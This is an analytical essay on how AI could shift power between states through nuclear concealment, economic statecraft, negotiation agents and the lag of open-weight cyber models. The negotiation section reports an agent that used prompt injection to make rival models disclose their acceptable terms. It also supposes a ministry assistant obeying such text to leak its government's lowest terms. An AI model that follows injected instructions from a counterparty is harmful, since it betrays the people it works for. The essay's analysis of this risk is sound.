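Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons have made hiding and hardening these forces less effective. By their estimate, an American warhead launched from a submarine had a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 percent chance in 2017. They also show how satellites and drones could watch much of North Korea's road network. They wrote before today's AI models, which would strengthen the part of their argument about processing images and signals.

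In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider whether AI could help a state find hidden nuclear weapons, disable the systems that command them or shoot down any that survive. They doubt that AI will end deterrence because, like James Fearon, they doubt that an attacker could be confident enough of success at the first attempt. But they expect AI to make nuclear relations more dangerous as states react to the possibility that such an attack could succeed.

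Both accounts can be right about different countries. If an attacker has a 98 percent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, it has about a 90 percent chance of destroying all of a force of five, but only a 13 percent chance of destroying all of a force of 100. Lieber and Press's North Korean example concerns a small arsenal in a small country. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's doubts are strongest for large arsenals that include submarines.

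In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that AI may help the side that hides. A system for finding missiles depends on data that the other side can falsify. AI could help a state generate false signals, coordinate decoys and work out what a rival's software will mistake for a real launcher.

Geist also contributed to RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), which examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. On hiding and finding, it treats deception as a serious way to counter the growing number of sensors. The study deals with warfare in general, so its conclusions may apply less well to submarines, which depend more on silence than on false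 signals.

Decoys show how the same technology can help either side. Suppose Corvia adds 400 convincing decoys to its 100 launchers, and Estmark has 300 warheads. Even if Estmark finds all 500 objects and every warhead destroys its target, it will hit only about 60 real launchers and leave 40. But if AI lets Estmark rule out 300 of the decoys, only 200 objects remain and it can hit them all. Corvia then needs better decoys, perhaps ones that give off heat and radio signals as well as looking right in photographs.

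Corvia has cheaper options too. It can move its trucks more often, keep some in tunnels, jam radar satellites or stay off the radio. It can also use AI to examine its own forces as a rival would and remove the patterns that give them away. A few surviving launchers are enough, so these measures don't have to defeat every sensor. Estmark's task is harder because it has to overcome all of Corvia's measures at the same time.

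AI will probably not expose every weapon in a large arsenal, so some would likely survive an attack. The case for survival is weaker for a country with only a handful of launchers or one submarine at sea, and it could fail for any country if a new sensor made most of the ocean visible at once.

### Fear of exposure

Corvia's government may act as if its weapons were exposed even if they are not. It can test whether its own sensors can find its submarines, but not whether Estmark has a secret way to find them. If Estmark's scientists do much of their work in data centres, Corvia's spies may see no signs either way. After the cryptography announcements of December 2026, Corvia would also have to wonder whether Estmark could read messages sent to Corvia's submarines.

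A government that fears its nuclear weapons could be found and destroyed can build more launchers, which costs money and may alarm its neighbours. It can also plan to fire as soon as its radars indicate an attack, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Both launch policies make the force harder to disarm but increase the risk that a false alarm or a single officer starts a nuclear war.

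Estmark can't easily calm this fear. If it has no secret method, it can't prove that. If it does have one and uses it as a threat, Corvia would move its launchers and change its codes. Revealing hidden access to a network has the same drawback.

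## How AI could improve a state's economic decisions

AI could help a government make better economic choices, for example by showing which imports a rival can't replace. People often confuse this with the claim that AI makes the whole economy produce more, but either can be true without the other. A country whose companies grow rich from AI may still impose a tariff that hurts its own economy more than its rival's, and a slow-growing country may choose its sanctions very well.

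### Mapping supply chains

A carmaker knows who sells it brakes but may not know who mined the metal in the brake sensor. Governments face the same problem across thousands of products, and they need to trace these supply chains to find their own weak points and their rivals'. British officials used to commission a separate study for each question. The results took months and soon went out of date.

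Britain's Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme uses machine learning to link records from commercial and government data. *Final evaluation of the Global Supply Chains Intelligence Pilot* (Matthews, 2023), a report from the research company Ipsos, found that a manual investigation took three to six months and cost £94,000 to £188,000. An investigation with the new system took a month or less and cost £5,000 on top of the cost of the platform. Altana (2025), the platform's supplier, reports a contract of £8 million over three years. If each investigation saves £89,000, the government would recover that money after about 90 investigations. Six departments would reach that number within the three years if each ran five investigations a year, the lower of the two rates that Matthews assumes.

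Matthews also proposes a formula for the value of speed. If p is the chance of some economic damage, C its cost, R the time the government takes to spot the threat and respond, and T the time it has before the harm is done, the size of the problem is:

p × C × (R/T)

Suppose Estmark faces a 10 percent chance of a shortage that would cost $100 million, and has four months to prevent it. If mapping the supply chain takes six months and responding takes two, the formula gives $20 million. Cutting the mapping to one month reduces that to $7.5 million. But if ministers need ten months to agree on a response, Estmark will act too late however fast its analysts work. The formula is better for ranking threats than for predicting losses, because if the response is slow enough, the result exceeds the damage the shortage could do.

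There is less evidence that the British programme has improved decisions. Matthews values an operational investigation at £200,000 and a policy one at £100,000, but these figures are assumptions. *Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme* (Male and Turner, 2026), a government account, credits the programme with informing major policy decisions and finding vulnerabilities in critical supply chains, without naming any. It also describes how hard it was to give other departments the data that the trade department had.

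The British pilot did not use generative AI, which can find links between companies that no database contains. Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) showed this for the semiconductor industry in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to search 170 million archived pages from companies' websites for suppliers, partners and owners. When people checked a sample, 88 percent of the pages the model had flagged did describe a business relationship, and the model had caught 70 percent of the pages that described one.

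Köse and colleagues then compared their map with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among the companies that both covered, the model had found 1,692 supply links and the database listed 3,031, but only 380 were in both. The database lacked 1,312 of the model's links, or about 78 percent. Some of these must be mistakes, but at the error rate found in the human check, only about 200 would be. The model had also missed 87 percent of the links in the database. A government that used either source alone would miss most of the links in the other. Searching company websites would also not reveal secret sales of restricted chips, because the seller will not list the buyer there.

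A model can also describe which products are used to make others without reading about particular companies. Fetzer, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Production Networks*, asked models to propose links among more than 5,000 products and then recheck each one. *Deciphering the global production network from cross-border firm transactions* (2025) built a similar network from a billion real transactions and found structural similarities between the two. This suggests that a model's general knowledge of manufacturing is fairly sound. Any state can get this kind of map cheaply, so a state with access to private transaction records has a better chance of learning something its rivals don't know.

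### Choosing sanctions and export controls

Suppose Estmark wants to restrict exports to its rival Corvia, which buys 80 percent of its supply of an industrial solvent from Estmark. A ban on solvent exports could hurt Corvia, but a map of the solvent makers' own suppliers shows that they depend on a Corvian mineral, which Corvia could withhold in return. Estmark might then restrict a different product, or stockpile the mineral first. AI can help most with questions like this, about the immediate damage to each side.

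Predicting whether Corvia will give in is much harder. A well-known database of sanctions lists 40 successes in 115 cases. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 and accepted only five as successes. A model trained on the original data would estimate that sanctions work about 35 percent of the time, while one trained on Pape's version would estimate about 4 percent. More computing won't settle which is right, because experts disagree about what counts as success and there are few cases to learn from.

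The target also adapts. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and several of its allies blockaded Qatar, which had relied on its neighbours for much of its food. Qatar flew in thousands of dairy cows and was soon producing its own milk. Fetzer and colleagues used the blockade to test their product network. Feld writes in *Work in Progress* that they found strong evidence that the shock spread along the links between products, and signs that Qatar had moved critical production home. The blockade ended in 2021 without Qatar accepting its neighbours' demands. A government could use such a network to estimate which industries a target would rebuild first, though the target could also use it to decide what to rebuild.

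### Catching evasion

Oil tankers carrying sanctioned cargo often switch off the transponders that broadcast their positions. In *Charting the Uncharted*, Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to group ships by behaviour, which let them track hidden shipments of crude oil from 2017 to 2023 and detect unauthorised transfers between ships. They studied sanctions on Iran, Syria, North Korea, Venezuela and Russia. Customs agencies are buying similar tools. Altana (2024) announced that US Customs had selected it to modernise enforcement and border clearance.

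A small improvement in detection can have a large effect if the penalty is high. Suppose a smuggler earns $10 million from each successful voyage and loses a ship and cargo worth $90 million if caught. If the authorities catch 5 percent of voyages, the smuggler makes an average of $5 million per voyage. If they catch 15 percent, the smuggler loses an average of $5 million and has reason to stop. This works only if the government is willing to seize ships, so a state that can identify every tanker but fears a confrontation at sea gains little from better tracking.

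AI can also help smugglers and others get past the checks that banks, shippers and employers run. According to FBI guidance cited in RUSI's *Beware the Robots*, North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs abroad under false identities, have used face-swapping software in video interviews. Employers then need better checks just to catch as many of them as before. Such deception costs little, but every bank, shipper and employer that might encounter it has to pay for better checks.

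### Negotiating trade terms

Companies already let AI agents negotiate. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone are among the firms that use them for supplier deals (MIT Sloan, 2026). *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on how such agents behave, a competition that produced 180,098 negotiations. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for AI agents and could revise them after a preliminary round. In the final, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of three exercises: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

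Another AI model scored each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness. Across all the negotiations, warmer agents gained more and left their opponents more satisfied, mainly because they reached agreement more often. In completed deals alone, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the rental and job exercises, while dominant agents did better. For example, a hypothetical agent that reaches agreement in 90 percent of its negotiations and earns 50 points from each deal averages 45 points per negotiation, while a tougher one that reaches agreement in 70 percent and earns 60 points from each deal averages 42.

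Participants chose how warm to make their agents, so those who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. The agents also had no past or future dealings with each other, whereas states negotiate with the same neighbours for decades. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating, as a state facing coercion might.

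Two of the most successful agents used methods that depend on how language models work. One reasoned at length about its goals, its limits and the other side's priorities before making offers, and hid this reasoning from its opponent. It earned the most points in the exercises with several issues, and its opponents were still among the most satisfied. The other used prompt injection, inserting text into the conversation that opposing models followed as instructions, and got them to reveal the terms they would accept. This agent was among the best at winning value for itself, but its opponents were among the least satisfied.

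If a ministry's AI assistant reads the other side's drafts in a trade negotiation, it might comply with a request in them to disclose its government's lowest acceptable terms, which a human negotiator would ignore. The government can protect itself by keeping those terms out of the files the assistant can reach.

Differences in ability between AI agents also affect prices. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* reports that buyers whose agents were weaker than the sellers' paid around 2 percent more than they would have with equally capable agents. If this result from shopping also held for government purchases, a state spending $50 billion would pay about $1 billion extra. In another test, an agent agreed to pay $900 for a phone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. A finance ministry could lose far more from one such mistake than it had gained by bargaining well.

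Better negotiation doesn't always shift power. Suppose two countries, Estmark and Corvia, agree to cut tariffs. Estmark's cut on fish costs it 2 and gives Corvia 7, while Corvia's cut on machinery costs it 3 and gives Estmark 8. Overall, Estmark gains 6 and Corvia gains 4. AI could find many such exchanges among thousands of tariffs, but most would make both countries richer without making either much stronger relative to the other.

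### Measuring the economy and spending public money

Governments make economic decisions before they know how the economy is doing, because official figures arrive weeks after a quarter ends and statisticians later revise them. Nowcasting means estimating the present state of the economy from data that arrive sooner, such as card payments, shipping and factory surveys. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has published a nowcast of American output, GDPNow, since 2014, using a statistical model far simpler than a language model.

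In early 2025, the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model estimated that US output was falling at an annual rate of more than 2 percent. The first official estimate was a fall of 0.3 percent. The model overstated the fall because traders were rushing gold into the country and it counted the gold as ordinary imports, which official statistics largely do not. Economists who knew about the gold could correct the estimate, and the Atlanta Fed published an adjusted version. A language model that reads the news might have noticed the problem sooner, but only if someone had reported why the gold was arriving.

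Better estimates of a rival's economy may be more useful to a government than slightly better figures for its own. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth with the brightness of night-time lights in satellite images and concluded that autocracies overstate their growth by about 35 percent. On that estimate, a dictatorship that reports 4 percent growth has actually grown by about 3 percent. A government that knows this can better judge whether its sanctions are working. AI can add evidence from ships, factories and job advertisements to such estimates.

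Machine learning has also helped allocate public money. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo used satellite images and mobile phone records to choose who would receive emergency cash. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken et al., 2022) found that this method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government was considering. Using a full household register would have been more accurate still, but Togo did not have one.

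Togo could check its method for identifying poor people against surveys. But the spending that affects power between states, such as on a port, a chip factory or a research programme, takes a decade or more to show results. A model can compare costs and find duplicated projects, but it gets little feedback on which big investments pay off.

### Planning ahead and setting traps

Pruet and colleagues warn of traps in which a move that looks good turns out badly several steps later, and these traps could also be economic. Whether a state can avoid one depends on its planning horizon, which they define as the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably evaluate, given realistic time, computing power and noise.

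Suppose Estmark offers Corvia very cheap batteries for its power grid. The numbers show Corvia's total gain or loss after each step.

| Step | What happens | Corvia's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corvia buys the batteries | +10 |
| 2 | Corvia's own battery maker closes | +6 |
| 3 | Its engineers and suppliers leave the industry | +3 |
| 4 | Estmark stops deliveries during a dispute | −20 |

Corvia accepts its rival's offer, which is a trap, unless it plans at least four steps ahead. Improving its planning from one step to three therefore makes no difference, which is why Pruet and colleagues expect sudden jumps in what a state can do as its planning improves. They also expect states, even those with no wish to escalate, to be tempted to set traps when they would lose little if the rival declined. Their example of a trap is reorganising military logistics. They present the argument as a possibility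 and give no measurements.

The argument fits chess better than it fits economic rivalry. In chess, both players can see the board and neither can change the rules, but governments rewrite economic rules such as trade law and contracts, and other countries join in. In 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain, China restricted exports to Japan of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Japan responded by investing in an Australian mining company and using less of the metals, and its dependence on China fell. A planner who considered only the moves available in 2010 would not have foreseen that fall.

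Errors also build up, as they do in a long cyberattack. If a planner predicts each step correctly 90 percent of the time, a four-step forecast is right about 66 percent of the time. At 70 percent per step, that falls to 24 percent. More computing lets a system examine more sequences of moves, but the results are only as reliable as its predictions of how companies, voters and ministers will react.

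States can see many economic traps without AI. For years before 2022, Poland, the Baltic states and the United States warned Germany that Russia could exploit its dependence on Russian gas. German leaders understood the argument and judged the risk acceptable. A better planning system would have given them one more warning to weigh against cheap energy. Deep planning probably helps most with narrow, well-documented problems, such as the order in which to buy up scarce components, where an AI system can identify most of the possible moves.

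### Hayek's objection

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a more general reason to doubt that a government can calculate good economic decisions. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts a planner needs are never all in one place. They include "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a half-empty ship, a machine that is idle on Thursdays or a supplier who can be persuaded to take a rush order. People use this knowledge in their own work without writing it down.

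Prices let people coordinate without anyone collecting all the relevant information. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, and it doesn't matter to most users whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and each user decides how to get by with less. To make these decisions centrally, a planner would have to learn how each user could economise.

Hayek's 1945 objection to central planning concerned where planners would get the numbers for their equations. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that computers could solve the equations, which doesn't address that problem. AI addresses it better because it can gather more of the knowledge, much of which was unrecorded in 1945 but now leaves a digital trace. Köse and colleagues used company websites to map suppliers that were largely missing from a commercial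 database, and a ministry could do the same with invoices, customs forms and sensor readings.

Three kinds of knowledge remain hard to collect. The first is knowledge that still leaves no record. The second is knowledge that people have a reason to hide. For example, a factory may tell a ministry that it can't spare any gas even if it could. The third is knowledge that doesn't exist until people need it. When Russian gas stopped flowing in 2022, German companies found more ways to save and replace it than many industry leaders had predicted. No system could have found those methods in the companies' files beforehand, because the companies had not yet worked them out.

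Hayek argued against planning a whole economy, but a state that wants an advantage over a rival can attempt much less. To choose an export ban, it has to find one product that the rival can't easily replace, and know a little more than the rival expects. Hayek's objection still applies to predicting the ban's harm, which depends on how thousands of the rival's companies respond. AI is therefore more useful for finding such a product than for predicting how long the rival will take to replace it.

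### Whether AI makes the economy grow faster

Generative AI has advanced furthest in software development, so the field is an early test of how much the technology adds to output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

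| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. People still have to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them.

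They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight in a single stage of production, that elasticity gives:

output = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

In a simple example, output depends on AI-assisted work and the human effort that has to follow it, with equal weight on each. Increasing the AI-assisted work to 2.8 times its starting level raises output by only 24 percent, and even an unlimited amount would raise it by no more than 26 percent. If the human effort doubles as well, output rises by 127 percent in total. The equal weights are a simplification, but the example shows why a country might gain more from training reviewers or simplifying approvals than from buying a better AI model.

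The developers in this study chose to use AI, so the tools may not have caused the whole increase. Randomised trials avoid that problem. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three such trials, covering 4,867 developers, and found that an early coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Demirer and colleagues also cite a trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19 percent less productive. Their own data leave out software that companies write for internal use, where the gains could be larger or smaller.

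A 30 percent rise in one industry's output adds little to a whole economy. If software made up 3 percent of a country's output, a 30 percent rise in software would increase total output by 0.9 percent, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year over five years. A large effect on growth requires similar gains in many other industries.

Small differences in growth do matter if they last. If two economies start out equal, one grows at a rate g and the other grows d faster, then after T years the faster one is larger by a factor of:

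((1 + g + d)/(1 + g))^T

The table uses a base rate of 2 percent a year.

| Extra growth per year | Lead after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 5 points | 27% | 61% | 160% |

One extra percentage point of annual growth for ten years would let a state spend 10 percent more on its armed forces than its rival while both devote the same share of output to them. That advantage would be useful but rarely decisive. Five extra points would change the relationship between the two countries within a decade, but would mean growth of about 7 percent a year, which no large, rich economy has sustained for that long in recent times. The gap would also open only if the rival did not adopt the same technology.

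Some models predict much faster growth. Pruet and colleagues cite one from the research group Epoch AI in which world productivity grows by about 26 percent a year, doubling in three years. It assumes that developers can reach artificial general intelligence with 2,500 times the computing used to train the largest models so far. The forecast is for the whole world, so it is not by itself a reason to expect one state to pull ahead of another.

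## How long a lead lasts and what turns it into power

AI gives a state an advantage over its rivals only while they lack the same technology or fail to use it. In cyber operations, rivals now get the technology within about half a year, because some companies publish models that anyone can download. How much a state gains depends on what it can do in those months, and on how quickly its agencies and companies learn to use the models.

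### How far open-weight models trail

One way to measure a lead is to see how long it takes an open-weight model to match the test scores of a closed model, which people can use only through its developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives the network comparison less weight because it has only a few networks to test on. AISI also made little effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

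Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, was still well behind that July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. The leading models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run arbitrary code, while Kimi K3 turned none into such an attack.

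In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the same basic model with much more computing used in the later stages of training. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. The figures in the table come from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

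| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small hardened network, starting inside | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 2 of 10 attempts |
| Harder version, starting outside | Finished 1 of 10 attempts | Reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, so either model could be much better than the other. The test ranges also had no defenders to respond to alarms. But the results fit AISI's conclusion that the lag has held. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, or about five months counting to November, when Moonshot published the weights. By then OpenAI's Astra models could solve Zero Energy every time.

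Comparing models on a single day can be misleading, because the best models improve in jumps. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability on its release day, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and two above GPT-6 Astra. Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

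### Converting months into capability

A lag in months can be turned into a difference in ability if the pace of progress is known. If the cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, doubles every D months, a model that is L months ahead has a horizon longer by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

AISI's February 2026 estimate of the doubling time, D, was 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the leading model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower can. If the leading model can handle tasks that take an expert eight hours, the follower can handle tasks that take an expert roughly three to four and a half hours.

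| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI's older estimate) | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months (hypothetical) | 2.5 times | 5.0 times |

With time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, the lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025 meant that the leading models' horizons were 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as those of the models behind them, so the lead has since shrunk in ability as well as in time. That holds only if progress has not sped up, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat AISI's trend in the spring. If horizons now double every three months, a seven-month lead is a larger gap in ability than a ten-month lead was in 2025.

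### When a few months are enough

A factor of two or three matters most on targets of intermediate difficulty. It makes no difference on targets that both models can break into or that are too hard for either. A state whose target resembled Zero Energy would have gone from no access with GPT-5.6 Sol to nearly certain access with GPT-6 Astra a few months later.

Some gains also outlast the lead that produced them. Suppose Estmark has a five-month lead over Corvia and finds ten zero-days a month in software that Corvia uses. By the time Corvia gets an equally good model, Estmark has 50. The table shows how many still work, depending on the share of remaining flaws Corvia finds and fixes each month.

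| Share fixed each month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 14 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

If repairs are slow, a five-month lead gives Estmark a usable stock for more than a year. The access it establishes in Corvia's networks during the lead can last even longer, as Volt Typhoon's did. Corvia can also never take back documents that Estmark has copied.

Defenders can store up gains in the same way. AISI regards the lag as time to prepare before attackers get the same ability without safeguards, and Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders that head start. But Moody's found that the median time to patch exploited flaws was 87 days, which is about two-fifths of a seven-month lag and nearly three-quarters of a four-month one.

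A short lead is worth little when its gains can't be stored. Better translation software gives an intelligence agency an advantage that grows only during the months when its rival has nothing similar. One extra percentage point of annual growth, sustained for five months, leaves an economy about 0.4 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

### Computing power

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power than in AI models. The size of the computing lead depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. The figures below come from Segal and from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

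| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI computing clusters, May 2025 (Segal) | About 75% | 15% |
| AI computing power by destination since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% |
| AI computing power by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |

The 5 percent figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total and would raise the Chinese share to between 7 and 8 percent. American rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent computers abroad.

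On any of these measures the United States has at least five times as much computing power as China, yet Chinese models trail by only a few months. Training one good model takes a small share of the world's computing power, and better training methods keep reducing the amount needed. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers.

The surplus matters more once a model exists, because a state with five times the computing power can run five times as many copies of the same agent. Cheap models reduce that advantage. At list prices, AISI's attempts on a cyber range with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A government could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Albert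 Ziegler of the security company XBOW as finding that cheaper models can now overtake the best ones if they get more time. Half a year earlier, he says, an open model would have lost track of a long task. More time or attempts won't help if the target is beyond the cheap model's abilities. DeepSeek's model made less progress on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an American model seven months older.

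The American share could also fall. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2 percent of US output. But it calls the US lead fragile because electricity supply, permits and local opposition are slowing construction in the United States, while China and the Gulf states are trying to attract or build more clusters.

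### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. These controls have probably done more than anything else to preserve the US lead in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's own output will equal 23 million H100s, which means Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power.

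Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach only about 11 percent. After that, each chip's weaker performance becomes the bigger problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, which makes hardware the longest-lasting part of the American lead.

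The US government has itself loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and a rule followed in January. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100, so a million of them would provide more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

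The controls limit how much AI a rival can run, but the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that they don't stop it from building a model only months behind the best. Their effect on power therefore depends on how many chips the rival's intended use requires. A spy agency needs few chips to enter thirty networks, but a country needs a great many to give capable agents to every company and ministry.

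### Copying and open release

A developer can also catch up through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3 and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. The article suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was good at general tests and poor at hacking, since Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge.

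If that is right, a model that refuses to write attacks also makes the skill harder to copy. But the protection would not have lasted long. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 three months after Kimi K3 was released, and Moonshot credits its progress to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. How much Moonshot copied remains uncertain, because Kratsios speaks for a government competing with China and Moonshot has reasons to stress its own engineering.

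Stealing a model's parameters would end a lead at once, because the thief would have the same model as its developer and would lack only the computers to run as many copies.

Open release has the same effect for every country at once. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it gave any government with suitable computers the cyber abilities of June's best closed models, and nobody can recall the weights. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before the release (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model evidently still has a lot of hacking skill, perhaps because a model that programs well needs little special training to attack a network. It also refused none of AISI's tasks.

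China could have used the model for months before anyone else had it, but Moonshot's decision gave up that lead over countries without a comparable model of their own. In return, Chinese companies gain foreign users and influence over what those users build.

### Models the public cannot use

AISI's comparison starts from the date a company announces a model, so a government that gets the model before then has a longer lead than the published lag. The Claude model that found the new attack on structured lattices was still unreleased when Anthropic published the result.

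Competition between American companies makes such a lead hard to keep. Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026 with restricted access. About a month later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts in AISI's first tests, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. Both companies are American, so the United States lost no ground to a rival state. But a policy that depends on one company restricting access will fail if a second company is a month behind and doesn't restrict its own model.

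On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the cyber risks of frontier models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order directed officials to develop a classified test for deciding which models count as "covered". They were also to develop a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence.

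If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a 30-day head start makes it about 16 percent longer, which is generally a small gain. The head start could still be useful for finding zero-days, since an agency can run many copies of a model for a month and keep the vulnerabilities it finds.

The US government soon went further than the order. Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)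 reports that the company objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

Critics concluded that the voluntary framework was a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this when the president signed the order. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says officials reportedly finished the framework in August and declined to publish it. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that Fable was withdrawn less for security than because of the administration's long feud with Anthropic. The limit on GPT-5.6 two weeks later is evidence against this, because OpenAI had no such feud. Officials may have acted against Anthropic for both reasons.

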